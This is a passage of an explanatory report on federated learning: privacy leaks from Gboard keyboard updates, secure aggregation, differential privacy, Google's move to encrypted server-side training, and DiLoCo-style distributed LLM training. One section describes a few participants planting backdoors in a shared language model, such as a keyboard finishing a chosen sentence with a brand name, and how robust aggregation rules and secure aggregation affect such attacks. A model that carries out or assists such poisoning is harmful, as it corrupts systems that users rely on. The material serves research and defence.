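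Each simulated phone held between 16 and 256 four-word sentences. Suliman and Leith recovered the typed words with high accuracy, whether the phone had made one pass over its data or many. The main limit was the model's dictionary of 9,502 words, because a name or slang word outside it appears only as "unknown". They also put many of the words back in order. The reconstructed sentences were closest to the originals after up to 1,000 passes, but some were close after a single pass. For comparison, 20 passes worked best for McMahan and colleagues on digits.

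Text leaks easily because the correct answer to each training example is a word that the user typed. Training raises the model's score for that word and leaves a detectable change in the weights tied to it. Google researchers warned of this kind of leak in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016).

Neither training in small batches nor adding random noise at each training step hid the words. Enough noise added once, to the finished weights, did hide them, but the amount that garbled the sentences also made the model useless. Suliman and Leith worked with simulated phones, so they did not show that anyone had read real users' messages. They also expect their method to work much less well on a model that predicts characters instead of words.

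Google has since changed the system. In 2022 Suliman and Leith knew of no real deployment of secure aggregation, a protocol that hides individual updates from the server. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that in June 2023 Google launched a US English next-word model that combined secure aggregation with differential privacy, which limits what a model can retain about any one person. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 keyboard language models trained with differential privacy, only two of which also used secure aggregation. For the others, Google relied on access controls and code reviews to keep individual updates hidden. It has since begun moving this training to isolated server hardware.

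### Disagreement about photographs

Evidence on images is more mixed. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild pictures from updates to modern image classifiers and object detectors, assuming an honest-but-curious server. They found reconstruction improbable in modern configurations, even when the update came from a single image. One small detector was vulnerable, but only when clients trained it in a mode meant for making predictions. The study excluded attackers with a generator trained on similar pictures, who the researchers acknowledge can do considerably better. Most of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which makes federated-learning software.

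Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, conclude that researchers have underestimated how much model updates leak. By only observing updates to an honestly trained network, they recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. Their method calculates the images directly, so it isn't ruled out by the failure of Valadi and colleagues' search for images that would produce a similar update. But the result is for FedSGD, in which each client sends one gradient, and doesn't show that an update from many local steps reveals as much.

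A dishonest server could also alter the model it sends out so that the updates clients return reveal more. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that clients run a statistical check on the model before training, and argues that with such checks these attacks are not a serious threat. The check can't help against a server that leaves the model unaltered and only reads the updates.

Uncertainty about leakage has already affected a real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. They did not extend the project after Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract. Valadi and colleagues, who describe the case, report that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to such methods, provided that someone assesses the specific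 risks.

### Secure aggregation with three clients

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate a sum without seeing the individual numbers. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 12 and 7, and the server has to compute their sum. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 130 becomes 30 and −9 becomes 91.

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know. A and B choose 40, A and C choose 85, and B and C choose 31. In each pair, one client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

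| Client | True value | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 +85 | 130, which becomes 30 |
| B | 12 | −40 +31 | 3 |
| C | 7 | −85 −31 | −109, which becomes 91 |
| Sum | 24 | 0 | 124, which becomes 24 |

Each number a client sends looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. A real update needs a separate mask for every weight, and the clients generate these masks from a short shared secret.

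Phones often disconnect. If C never replies, the server has 30 + 3 = 33, which still contains the masks that C's reply would have cancelled. Those masks add up to 116, or 16 after wrapping, and 33 − 16 gives 17, the correct sum for A and B. To let the server recover these masks, Bonawitz and colleagues have every client split its secrets into shares and distribute them among the other clients. If enough clients remain, their shares let the server rebuild the masks.

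If C's message was only late, however, the server could use the rebuilt masks to turn 91 back into 7. To prevent this, each client adds another random number, its private mask, to what it sends. The remaining clients help the server rebuild C's pair masks if C dropped out, or its private mask if C replied, but never both.

The protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. With about a thousand phones and a million numbers per update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol.

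The server still learns the sum. In a keyboard model, it could learn that somebody in the group typed a word, but not who. A small group offers less protection, since A and B could pool their values and subtract them from 24 to find C's.

Phones also exchange their keys through the server, so a malicious server could impersonate other phones during the exchange. Suliman and Leith argue that secure aggregation therefore offers no security benefit when one company runs both the server and the key system. Bonawitz and colleagues accept the weakness because the code for this stage is small enough to audit, and because an attacker who breaks in after the key exchange learns nothing. The objection is strong if the attacker is the company itself, but much weaker if the attacker is a later intruder or a curious employee.

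### Why the finished model needs its own protection

Secure aggregation limits who can see the individual updates but does not change what the model learns from them. If one person keeps typing a door code after the same phrase, the resulting change to their local model enters the sum whether or not it was masked. Anyone who later uses the shared model might get the code as a suggestion. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which trained models memorised their training data.

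Differential privacy limits this by comparing two training runs that differ only in whether one person's data are present. For every possible set of results, it requires that

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε · P(result without them) + δ

and the same with the two runs swapped. Here P means probability, e is about 2.718, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value is stricter. Suppose that, without a user's data, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that suggests that user's door code. Ignoring δ, adding the data can raise the chance to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, and to at most 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the limit is above 100%, so in this case it guarantees nothing.

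A federation usually achieves this in two steps:

1. Each client clips its update. If the update is longer than a fixed limit, the client shrinks it to that limit, so no one can change the sum by more than a known amount.
2. The server, or the clients between them, add random noise to the sum, large enough to hide a change of that size.

For a model with one weight and a clipping limit of 1, the standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 5.3 on the sum when ε = 1 and δ is one in a million. Averaging reduces this to 0.053 with 100 clients and 0.00053 with 10,000. Hiding each member therefore adds little noise to the model in a large federation but much more in a small one.

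That is the privacy loss from one round. Each further round adds to it, and over many rounds with a small ε the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Choosing clients at random and keeping the choice secret strengthens the guarantee, because nobody can be sure that a given person took part. Random selection is difficult with phones because they join when their owners plug them in. Xu and colleagues use a training method that gives a formal privacy guarantee without random selection.

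It also matters who adds the noise. If each of 10,000 phones adds noise of 5.3 before sending its update, the server can't learn much from any one phone, but the average has noise of 0.053, a hundred times as much as when the server adds 5.3 once to the sum. Secure aggregation is a compromise in which each phone adds only 0.053. That is too little to hide its own update, but the server sees only the sum of the updates, where the noise combines to 5.3.

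| Protection | Can the server read one client's update? | Can the finished model memorise one person's data? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Secure aggregation only | No, if the server follows the protocol | Yes |
| Clipping, with noise added by the server | Yes | Only within the limit set by ε and δ |
| Secure aggregation, clipping and noise | No, if the server follows the protocol | Only within the limit set by ε and δ |

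The privacy guarantee has to cover all of a person's data together. Zhang and colleagues protect all the text from one user, because a model could still learn something the user typed many times if each message were protected separately. This protection reduces accuracy mainly for unusual users, as in the Reddit study by Yu and colleagues.

### Errors that a few participants can plant

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied participants who want the shared model to make a particular mistake on inputs they choose and work normally on all others. For example, an image classifier might label cars with racing stripes as birds, or a keyboard might finish a certain sentence with a particular brand name.

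On a next-word task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to make a planted error appear half the time. Attackers who could corrupt only the training data, and not the update itself, needed at least 400 participants to do the same. On photographs, one attacker taking part in one round planted an error that worked almost every time straight afterwards, without lowering accuracy on other pictures. These errors faded as honest clients continued training, some faster than others.

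Averaging dilutes an ordinary bad update, but one extreme value can pull a plain average arbitrarily far. Researchers have proposed many replacements, known as robust aggregation rules. Suppose four clients return changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth is either an attacker who returns 21 or an honest client with unusual data who returns 3.

| Rule | Result if the fifth client returns 21 | Result if the fifth client returns 3 |
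|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Median: take the middle value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean: drop the highest and lowest, then average | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Norm bounding: shrink any change above 2 to 2, then average | 1.2 | 1.2 |

All three robust rules stop the attacker. They also give the same result when the fifth client is honest, although the correct average is then 1.4, so a hospital with unusual patients would have no more influence than an attacker.

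Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) address this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. "Byzantine" is the field's term for participants that may send anything at all. Most such defences assume that all clients have identical data, and when the data differ, the three researchers could design attacks that got past them. They therefore average the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule, which makes its inputs more alike. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) describes the same problem. Rules strict enough to remove attackers also remove some honest clients, which pulls the result away from the average of the honest clients' updates.

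How much accuracy is lost depends on the aggregation rule. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on CIFAR-10 photographs, with non-IID data and 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, trimmed mean and norm bounding each reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum, which keeps only the one update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9%.

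### How many attackers a real federation would face

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two Google researchers, think much of this literature exaggerates the danger. Many studies assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of the clients. For a keyboard app installed on a billion phones, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who can only corrupt a phone's data, and 0.01% for those who break into the phone and control its updates.

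At those levels, with plain averaging and no defence, the first kind of attack lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%, and attacks through controlled updates lowered it to 73.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same attacks lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% and 82.9%, respectively. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, which seems overstated given the ten-point loss on handwritten characters. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules in place and 1% of clients compromised, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point, and norm bounding protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did.

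These experiments tested only attacks that try to lower overall accuracy, so they do not refute the findings of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose planted errors do not lower it. Eight attackers among 80,000 participants is 0.01%, which is within the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tested planted errors. It simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten at random each round. The clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. Older studies often let attackers take part in every round, but when a server picks a tenth of the clients at random, the chance that a given client takes part in five specified rounds is one in 100,000. Under the more realistic conditions, results varied more between datasets and between rounds, and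 several attacks that had looked strong stopped working or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Planted errors remain a threat, but they work less reliably than the early results suggested.

Platform developers seem to have reached a similar judgment. All 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer plain averaging, but only three offer any robust rule. For hospitals or banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professionally maintained software to prevent most deliberate attacks. Faulty labels, such as those from Site 48 in the brain-tumour study, are a more likely problem there.

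### A server that sees only the sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that robust rules need. In the example with the attacker, the five changes add up to 25. A server that sees only this total can't tell whether one client returned 21 or all five returned 5. It also can't calculate the median or find out who sent the extreme value. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that secure aggregation makes their attack easier for this reason.

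The conflict also affects honest federations such as MELLODDY, in which the drug companies could not tell whose data had helped. Groups of people can learn which members to trust on which questions, but a server with access only to sums cannot give good contributors more weight than careless ones.

Clipping limits both what a model can reveal about one person and how far one person can move the model. But under secure aggregation, phones have to do the clipping themselves, and an attacker can skip it. Talwar and colleagues propose a way to enforce it. Each phone splits its update into random-looking pieces and sends them to two or more servers, which can calculate the total together. No server can read an individual update as long as at least one of them is honest. The phone also attaches a cryptographic proof that its update meets agreed rules, such as a maximum size. The servers can use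 the proof to reject a change of 21 where the limit is 2, but they can't use it to tell whether a change of 2 comes from good data, bad data or an attacker.

Another compromise is to reveal a little more than the full sum. *SAFELearning* (2021) sorts participants into random groups and lets the server inspect part of each group's combined model to look for a group that stands out. Smaller groups make a bad member easier to find but hide each honest member among fewer others.

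### The European Data Protection Supervisor's assessment

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #1/2025* with Spain's data-protection agency in June 2025. The guide, which also describes hospitals' reasons for joining federations, presents federated learning as a real improvement on gathering raw data in one place, since clients share less and no single breach is likely to expose all the training data.

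However, the guide warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. It says reconstructing training data from updates is complicated and may be impossible in most cases, but developers have to assess the risk case by case from the start of a project. If personal data can leak, the organisations involved need safeguards. It also says data quality is harder to check in a federation because nobody can compare one client's records with another's.

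The guide suggests looking for statistical anomalies in the local updates to guard against bad members. To guard against leaks, it suggests secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy, but cautions that no privacy technology is a complete solution. A federation that follows both sets of advice has to decide how much the server may see, because anomaly checks are easier with access to individual updates and secure aggregation hides them. The guide describes the technology and its risks, and does not state an EDPS policy position.

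## Google's keyboard models, where training moved from phones to servers

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, has the longest published record of any federation of phones. Ever since Google began training models on users' phones, it has had to decide how much its server should be able to read. In 2018 the server could read each phone's update, and users had to trust Google not to look. In the system Google published in September 2026, phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form, and servers do all the training inside hardware meant to keep out even Google's own staff.

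### The first production models

One early model filtered search suggestions. When someone types "Let's eat at Charlie's", Gboard can offer a search for restaurants of that name. An existing model picked the suggestions, and Google wanted the new one to hide those that people would ignore. The training examples were past suggestions on each phone, labelled by whether the owner had tapped them.

Yang and colleagues trained a filter for Google's keyboard suggestions in rounds of about 100 phones (*Applied Federated Learning*, 2018). In a live test, it hid about a third of the suggestions, and users tapped the rest 14.5% more often. It also hid some useful suggestions, so total taps fell by 23%. A third version raised the tap rate by 51%, and total taps fell by only 18%.

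Measurements on the phones during training had predicted a better result for the first version, a 17.4% higher tap rate with 11% of the taps lost. Yang and colleagues suspect that the phones that trained the filter differed from the phones that used it. To train, a phone needed at least 2 GB of memory and had to meet the usual charging and wi-fi conditions, while the finished filter went to phones of every kind. The server also closed a round once 80% of the phones had replied, which favoured fast phones with stable connections.

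The developers wanted users in the United States and Canada but selected phones by language setting, and many phones in India default to US English. Those phones joined during the North American day, when it was evening in India, and the filter's errors rose in those hours.

Nobody at Google could open the training examples to look for mistakes, so the developers tested the design on invented data and a few donated examples, then inspected the finished model's weights. One input had a weight of zero over most of its range, so they concluded that they had set the range too wide.

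Google tested its next-word model against stronger alternatives. In *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained a network of 1.4 million weights for 3,000 rounds over four to five days, using 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. They trained the same kind of network on a server with 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets, and compared both with Gboard's existing n-gram model, which predicts a word from the frequency of short word sequences.

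| Measure | N-gram model | Server-trained network | Federated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct, on snippets held by Google | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| First suggestion correct, on text held by phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| First suggestion correct, live test | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |
| Suggestions that users tapped, live test | 2.13% | 2.36% | 2.35% |

Users tapped predictions from either network about 10% more often than predictions from the n-gram model, even though that model also drew on each user's own history and contacts. The federated network was slightly more accurate than the server-trained one on phones and in live typing, but users tapped the two networks' predictions equally often.

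This differs from the usual comparison of federated with pooled training because the two networks were trained on different text. The server's snippets were a few words long and came only from Google's apps, while the phones also held text from other apps. The two runs also used different variants of gradient descent. The result supports the original argument for federated learning, that data on people's devices can suit a task better than any data a company can collect. Hard and colleagues trained no local models, so they did not measure whether a user gained by joining.

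### Large populations make privacy cheaper

Neither of these models used secure aggregation or differential privacy, and in 2022 Suliman and Leith recovered typed words from updates to a Gboard model. Google had already clipped updates and added noise for a Spanish model in 2020, though with only a weak formal guarantee. In 2022 it announced the first formal guarantee for a production neural network trained directly on user data. Since 2023 it has required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model trained on user data.

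Because privacy loss adds up, engineers want each phone to take part rarely and at long intervals, but the number of available phones limits how far they can go. Xu and colleagues used at least 6,500 phones per round and estimated that 4.2 million phones could train the model for Spanish in Spain, so a phone could wait at most about 650 rounds between turns. A timer on each phone enforces the wait. The shortest gap between two turns was 313 rounds with the timer set to one day and 526 with it set to six days.

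The table shows four of Google's keyboard models. The last column gives ρ (rho), a measure of total privacy loss that engineers can convert into ε. A smaller ρ means a stricter privacy guarantee.

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most turns for one phone | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |
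| English, United States, with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 |

Portugal has the fewest phones and by far the weakest guarantee, despite the shortest training run.

When private models replaced non-private networks in the United States, Brazil and India, the share of predictions that users picked changed by only −0.39% to +0.19%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because Xu and colleagues had first trained the private models on public web text, which shortened training by about 1,000 rounds in one test.

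*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 such models in over 15 countries by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ at 10⁻¹⁰. Xu and Zhang call ε = 10 reasonable for a machine-learning model and ε = 1 strong. Ignoring δ, one person's data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 0.994. At 13.69 the limit is about 880,000 times, which formally rules out very little. Xu and Zhang point to audits suggesting that such models may be more private in practice than the worst case implies.

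The strictest privacy guarantee depended on a very large number of phones. For Portuguese in Brazil, more than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone took part more than twice, so at least 12 million phones had to train. In Spain, where the federation has fewer phones than that, Google reduced ε from 5.37 to 3.42 with a better method of coordinating the noise across rounds.

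### What phones could not do

In 2024, in *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly and colleagues described three problems that this approach had not solved.

Phones could train only small models because their memory and processors had become the main bottleneck. Daly and colleagues put the practical limit at 10 to 20 million weights, when large language models had hundreds of billions. Training only a small add-on, as LoRA does, would raise the limit, but not to billions of weights.

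Phones were also unreliable, so the server had to wait for enough of them to start a round, then for enough to reply. Phones that had to wait were more likely to drop out. If too few replied by the deadline, the round failed even though nothing was broken, which made real faults harder to find. The waiting also made experiments less trustworthy, because phones in one group could affect phones in the other, and a test assumes they don't.

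The third problem was that nobody outside Google could check what happened on the server. For the models with formal guarantees, the server added the noise, and users had to trust that it did. Google tried having phones add the noise themselves for a model that helps people select text on a screen, but the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

Daly and colleagues responded by proposing a new definition of federated learning. Under it, clients should keep "full control over their data", over which programs may use it and over how those programs anonymise the results. The definition draws on four principles that Google researchers had set out in 2021:

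- Users can see and control what happens to their data.
- Every part of the system gets as little information as possible.
- Released results reveal nothing unique to one person.
- Users or outside auditors can verify these claims.

Daly and colleagues' definition no longer requires raw data to stay on the device. That is convenient for a company planning to move data to its servers, and the familiar name could mislead readers who know only the older definition. Daly and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, writing that calling a system federated learning has never been enough to describe its privacy. Their definition is also stricter in one respect, since it calls for outside verification, which Google's own systems lacked at the time.

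### Encrypted uploads and a published program

The replacement relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), isolated areas of a server that encrypt their memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running inside. Zhang and colleagues suggested sending raw data to TEEs in 2023, and *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) worked out a general design. Google applied the idea in Gboard, first to find new words that people type, as described in Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, and then to train models.

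In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly and colleagues describe the training system, which works as follows:

1. Google's engineers write a training program and publish it in a public log, where outsiders can detect any later change. With it they publish digital fingerprints of the server software that may run it. Together these form an access policy.
2. A phone that is on wi-fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged prepares its training examples. It fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. It also checks that the service's software and the access policy are in the public log.
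3. The phone encrypts the examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them. Its work ends there.
4. When enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program in a TEE. The key service gives decryption keys only to software that the policy allows.
5. The program schedules the uploads over the training rounds, spacing each phone's turns as far apart as possible, and calculates how much noise the privacy target requires.
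6. In each round it distributes the work among other TEEs, which compute the gradients. The experiments used as few as 14 machines.
7. The program combines the results under differential privacy and releases only the protected model. Any other user data that leave the TEEs stay encrypted.

Under the new design, phones don't train models. They send training data to Google's servers, in a form that Google is not supposed to be able to read. Google assures users in its help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google", which fits the old design but not the new one.

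The design has to withstand an operator who tries to cheat. An operator who wants one person's number could add 999 invented phones that all hold 0, making the total equal to that number. Secure aggregation alone would then reveal it. In the new system, the published program adds noise regardless of who else participates. With the clipping limit of 1 and noise of 5.3 from the earlier example, the result would reveal very little about the one real phone.

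The operator could also run the same program many times and average the results until the noise cancelled out. To prevent this, the key service records each program's progress. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it would then release the model from round 200 again with new noise. The keys also expire. If they last 30 days and phones take six days to upload, the program has 24 days to finish.

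Moving training into a trusted execution environment (TEE) could ease the conflict between hiding updates and catching bad ones. A program in a TEE handles each user's data separately, so it could reject an outlier without showing the operator anything. Daly and colleagues don't report using a TEE this way.

### The phones that never had a turn

The old system left out most of the available phones. Daly and colleagues measured this for a Japanese language model that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at least once in that time, 8.5 million (24%) contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

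Each round required 6,500 phones, or 19.5 million turns in all, so the phones that contributed took 2.3 turns each on average. The selection was not random, because phones that were available often, or at times when few others were, had a better chance of being chosen. Yang and colleagues had noticed the same sort of bias in 2018, finding that phones that charged during the day tended to be older ones with weak batteries or on another continent.

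The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The same 19.5 million turns therefore averaged 1.1 per upload. Phones seldom failed partway, because preparing an upload takes much less work than training. Most of the available phones that did not upload in time had no suitable data.

The new system still leaves out some people who type on Gboard. A phone that is never on wi-fi while plugged in can't upload, and uploads that arrive after training begins aren't used for that model. Daly and colleagues also don't compare the owners of the newly included phones with the people the old system favoured.

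### Three times less privacy loss, the same typing

Having all the uploads at hand also reduces the noise, because the program can reuse each phone's data less often. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads. At 6,500 per round, they last about 1,800 rounds before any phone's data must be reused, so nobody's data are used more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the old system, a phone could have taken part up to eight times over the same period, with some of those rounds only 561 apart.

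| Comparison | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: phones or uploads used | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Japanese model: time over which phones contributed | 38 days | About 6 days |
| English model: most turns for one phone in 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| English model: noise needed for the same guarantee, relative to the clipping limit | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English model in the live test: ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
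| English model in the live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In a live test, Google ran the new English model on 3.5 million phones and the production model on another 3.5 million. The new model's privacy budget ρ was a third of the production model's. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed were about the same in both groups.

The threefold figure applies to ρ, and ε shrinks more slowly. Judging by the paired ρ and ε values Google has published for other models, the two budgets correspond to an ε of roughly 7.5 and 4.1, which is still a clear improvement. The paper's summary also mentions better accuracy, but the live test showed no improvement in typing.

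Adding participants therefore helped, mainly by making privacy easier to protect. With more phones to draw on, training used each person's data less often and needed less noise. The live test gave no sign that learning from a broader group improved typing on average. People whom the old system had missed could still have benefited, but Google published no separate results for them. The test also changed several things at once, including the set of participants, the schedule and the noise, so it can't show what each one contributed.

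The move to servers shows that Gboard did not need models trained on phones. Local training reduced communication between phones and the server, which is no longer a concern once the data is on the server. The result is close to a pooled model, since it learns from everyone's data in one place. The main differences are that nobody can look at the data and that the program limits each person's influence on the model.

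Moving training to servers leaves less of the interaction that some definitions of collective intelligence require. Each phone used to start training from a model averaged across other phones. Now it uploads its examples, Google's servers train a shared model on everyone's examples, and the phone later receives the finished model. Google's papers have also never compared a shared Gboard model with one trained on a single user's text, so the published evidence doesn't show how many users would do better with their own model.

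### What users still have to trust

Google moved training to servers expecting to train larger models, but the models it has trained this way so far have at most 10 million weights, which is no larger than phones could manage. Training much larger ones may require TEEs with graphics processors and faster communication between machines. Daly and colleagues also tried only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist.

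Users no longer have to trust that Google's server behaves well, but they do have to trust the hardware. Attackers have found weaknesses in current TEEs, some of which leak information through side channels, such as the timing of a program's operations or its pattern of memory use. Eichner and colleagues excluded these attacks from their first design, along with attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. They argue that an attacker would need both a flaw in the TEE and a compromised operator willing to exploit it. That is a real barrier against one rogue employee, but a weaker one against a data-centre operator with time, physical access and a known flaw. In Gboard's case, Google could plausibly be that operator.

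One remedy is to combine TEEs with cryptography, so that a broken TEE alone would not expose anyone's data. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes such a combination at Google for collecting statistics. Daly and colleagues don't include it in their training system.

Public verification also depends on someone reading the published program and checking whether it adds enough noise. Anyone can do this, but few Gboard users will. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could refuse to upload unless an independent auditor had also signed the software. As of their paper's 2025 revision, Google's production system did not require this.

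Daly and colleagues announced the system on Google's research blog on 2 October 2026. Their paper describes it as in production for Gboard, but does not say that every Gboard model has moved to it.

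## Language models trained by separate parties

Google's keyboard models have at most ten million weights. Language models that answer questions and write code have billions, so training them takes data-centre processors and very large amounts of text. Separate parties can build one together by each training a copy of the whole model and averaging the changes, as in FedAvg. They can also each train a different part and combine the parts afterwards.

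### DiLoCo

Large training runs normally keep thousands of processors in one place, because the processors exchange gradients at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, wanted to spread a run over several clusters with slow connections between them. Their method, *DiLoCo*, is a variant of FedAvg in which each cluster plays the part of a client:

1. All k clusters start from the shared weights w.
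2. Each cluster takes H training steps on its own share of the text, usually 500, with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models.
3. The clusters average their changes: Δ = (1/k) · Σᵢ (wᵢ − w), where wᵢ is cluster i's new weights.
4. A second optimizer applies Δ to the shared weights.

FedAvg would simply add Δ to w. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly, and used Nesterov momentum instead, which keeps a fading total v of earlier changes. In its standard form, with their settings, the update is

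v ← 0.9 · v + Δ

w ← w + 0.7 · (Δ + 0.9 · v)

If the clusters' average change to a weight is +0.1 in every round, momentum increases the step until it reaches 0.7, seven times what plain averaging would give. If the average change alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the steps stay close to 0.1 in size. Momentum therefore speeds up changes that keep the same direction from round to round.

In the main test, eight clusters trained a model with 150 million weights on C4, a public collection of web text. They started from a partly trained model and went through 128 rounds of 500 steps. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

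| Training method | Clusters exchange data | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | Never | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight clusters, ordinary training | Every step | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight clusters, DiLoCo | Every 500 steps | 1× | 15.02 |
| One cluster, eight times as many steps | Never | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Some of its lead comes from the second optimizer rather than from combining clusters, since a single cluster that applied the same momentum step to its own progress also improved. In the last row, one cluster processed the same total amount of text one batch after another, which produced a better model than working in parallel but took eight times as long.

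Douillard and colleagues also grouped the text by content, so that each cluster saw different material. Training was slower at first, but the final perplexity was 15.02, against 15.08 with shuffled text. Dividing the data unevenly did far less harm here than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on photographs, probably because web pages on different topics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, while clients with one class each share no labels.

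The largest of these models had 400 million weights. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, and the results matched ordinary training. The clusters don't wait for one another. A central program updates one of 24 pieces of the model at a time, using results from whichever clusters have reported. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight clusters spent 88% of their time on useful work, against 58% for ordinary training that drops failed chips and carries on. All the clusters belonged to Google, so the paper shows a gain in reliability but doesn't test cooperation between organisations.

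### Training over the internet

The training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, extended DiLoCo beyond a single company. Up to 14 approved participants, with 112 processors between them, trained it over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 72 billion weights, whose training anyone with the right hardware could join without approval.

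Even one message per round is a lot of data for a model this large, so each participant split its change into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 values as 32-bit numbers. The participant added what it had left out, slightly reduced, to its next change, so that a small but steady change would eventually be sent. A round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, whereas INTELLECT-1 had needed 8.3 minutes of communication for 38 minutes of computing.

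Open membership makes cheating more likely, especially when participants earn rewards, as they did here through Bittensor, a blockchain network. A validator program therefore tested submitted changes on small batches of text and measured how much each one lowered the loss. Participants had to train on text assigned to them, and they received a negative score if their change lowered the loss more on random text than on the assigned text. This discouraged copying. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes and the run used 16.9 of them. Secure aggregation would have made it impossible to inspect individual changes, but it was not needed for privacy here because the changes had no private data to reveal.

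Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that were trained in data centres. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.1%, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% and LLM360's K2 scored 65.5%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 80.6%, while LLaMA-2 scored 84.3% and K2 scored 82.9%. The scores show that training over the internet can produce a competent model, but they don't isolate the effect of averaging, because the three models learned from different text, and LLaMA-2 from nearly twice as much. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

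Covenant-72B is the largest completed run of this kind documented by late 2026, although other projects advertise models with more weights. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Weights × tokens, relative to Covenant-72B | Each participant holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
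| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 13% | The whole model |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 61% | The whole model |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 100% | The whole model |
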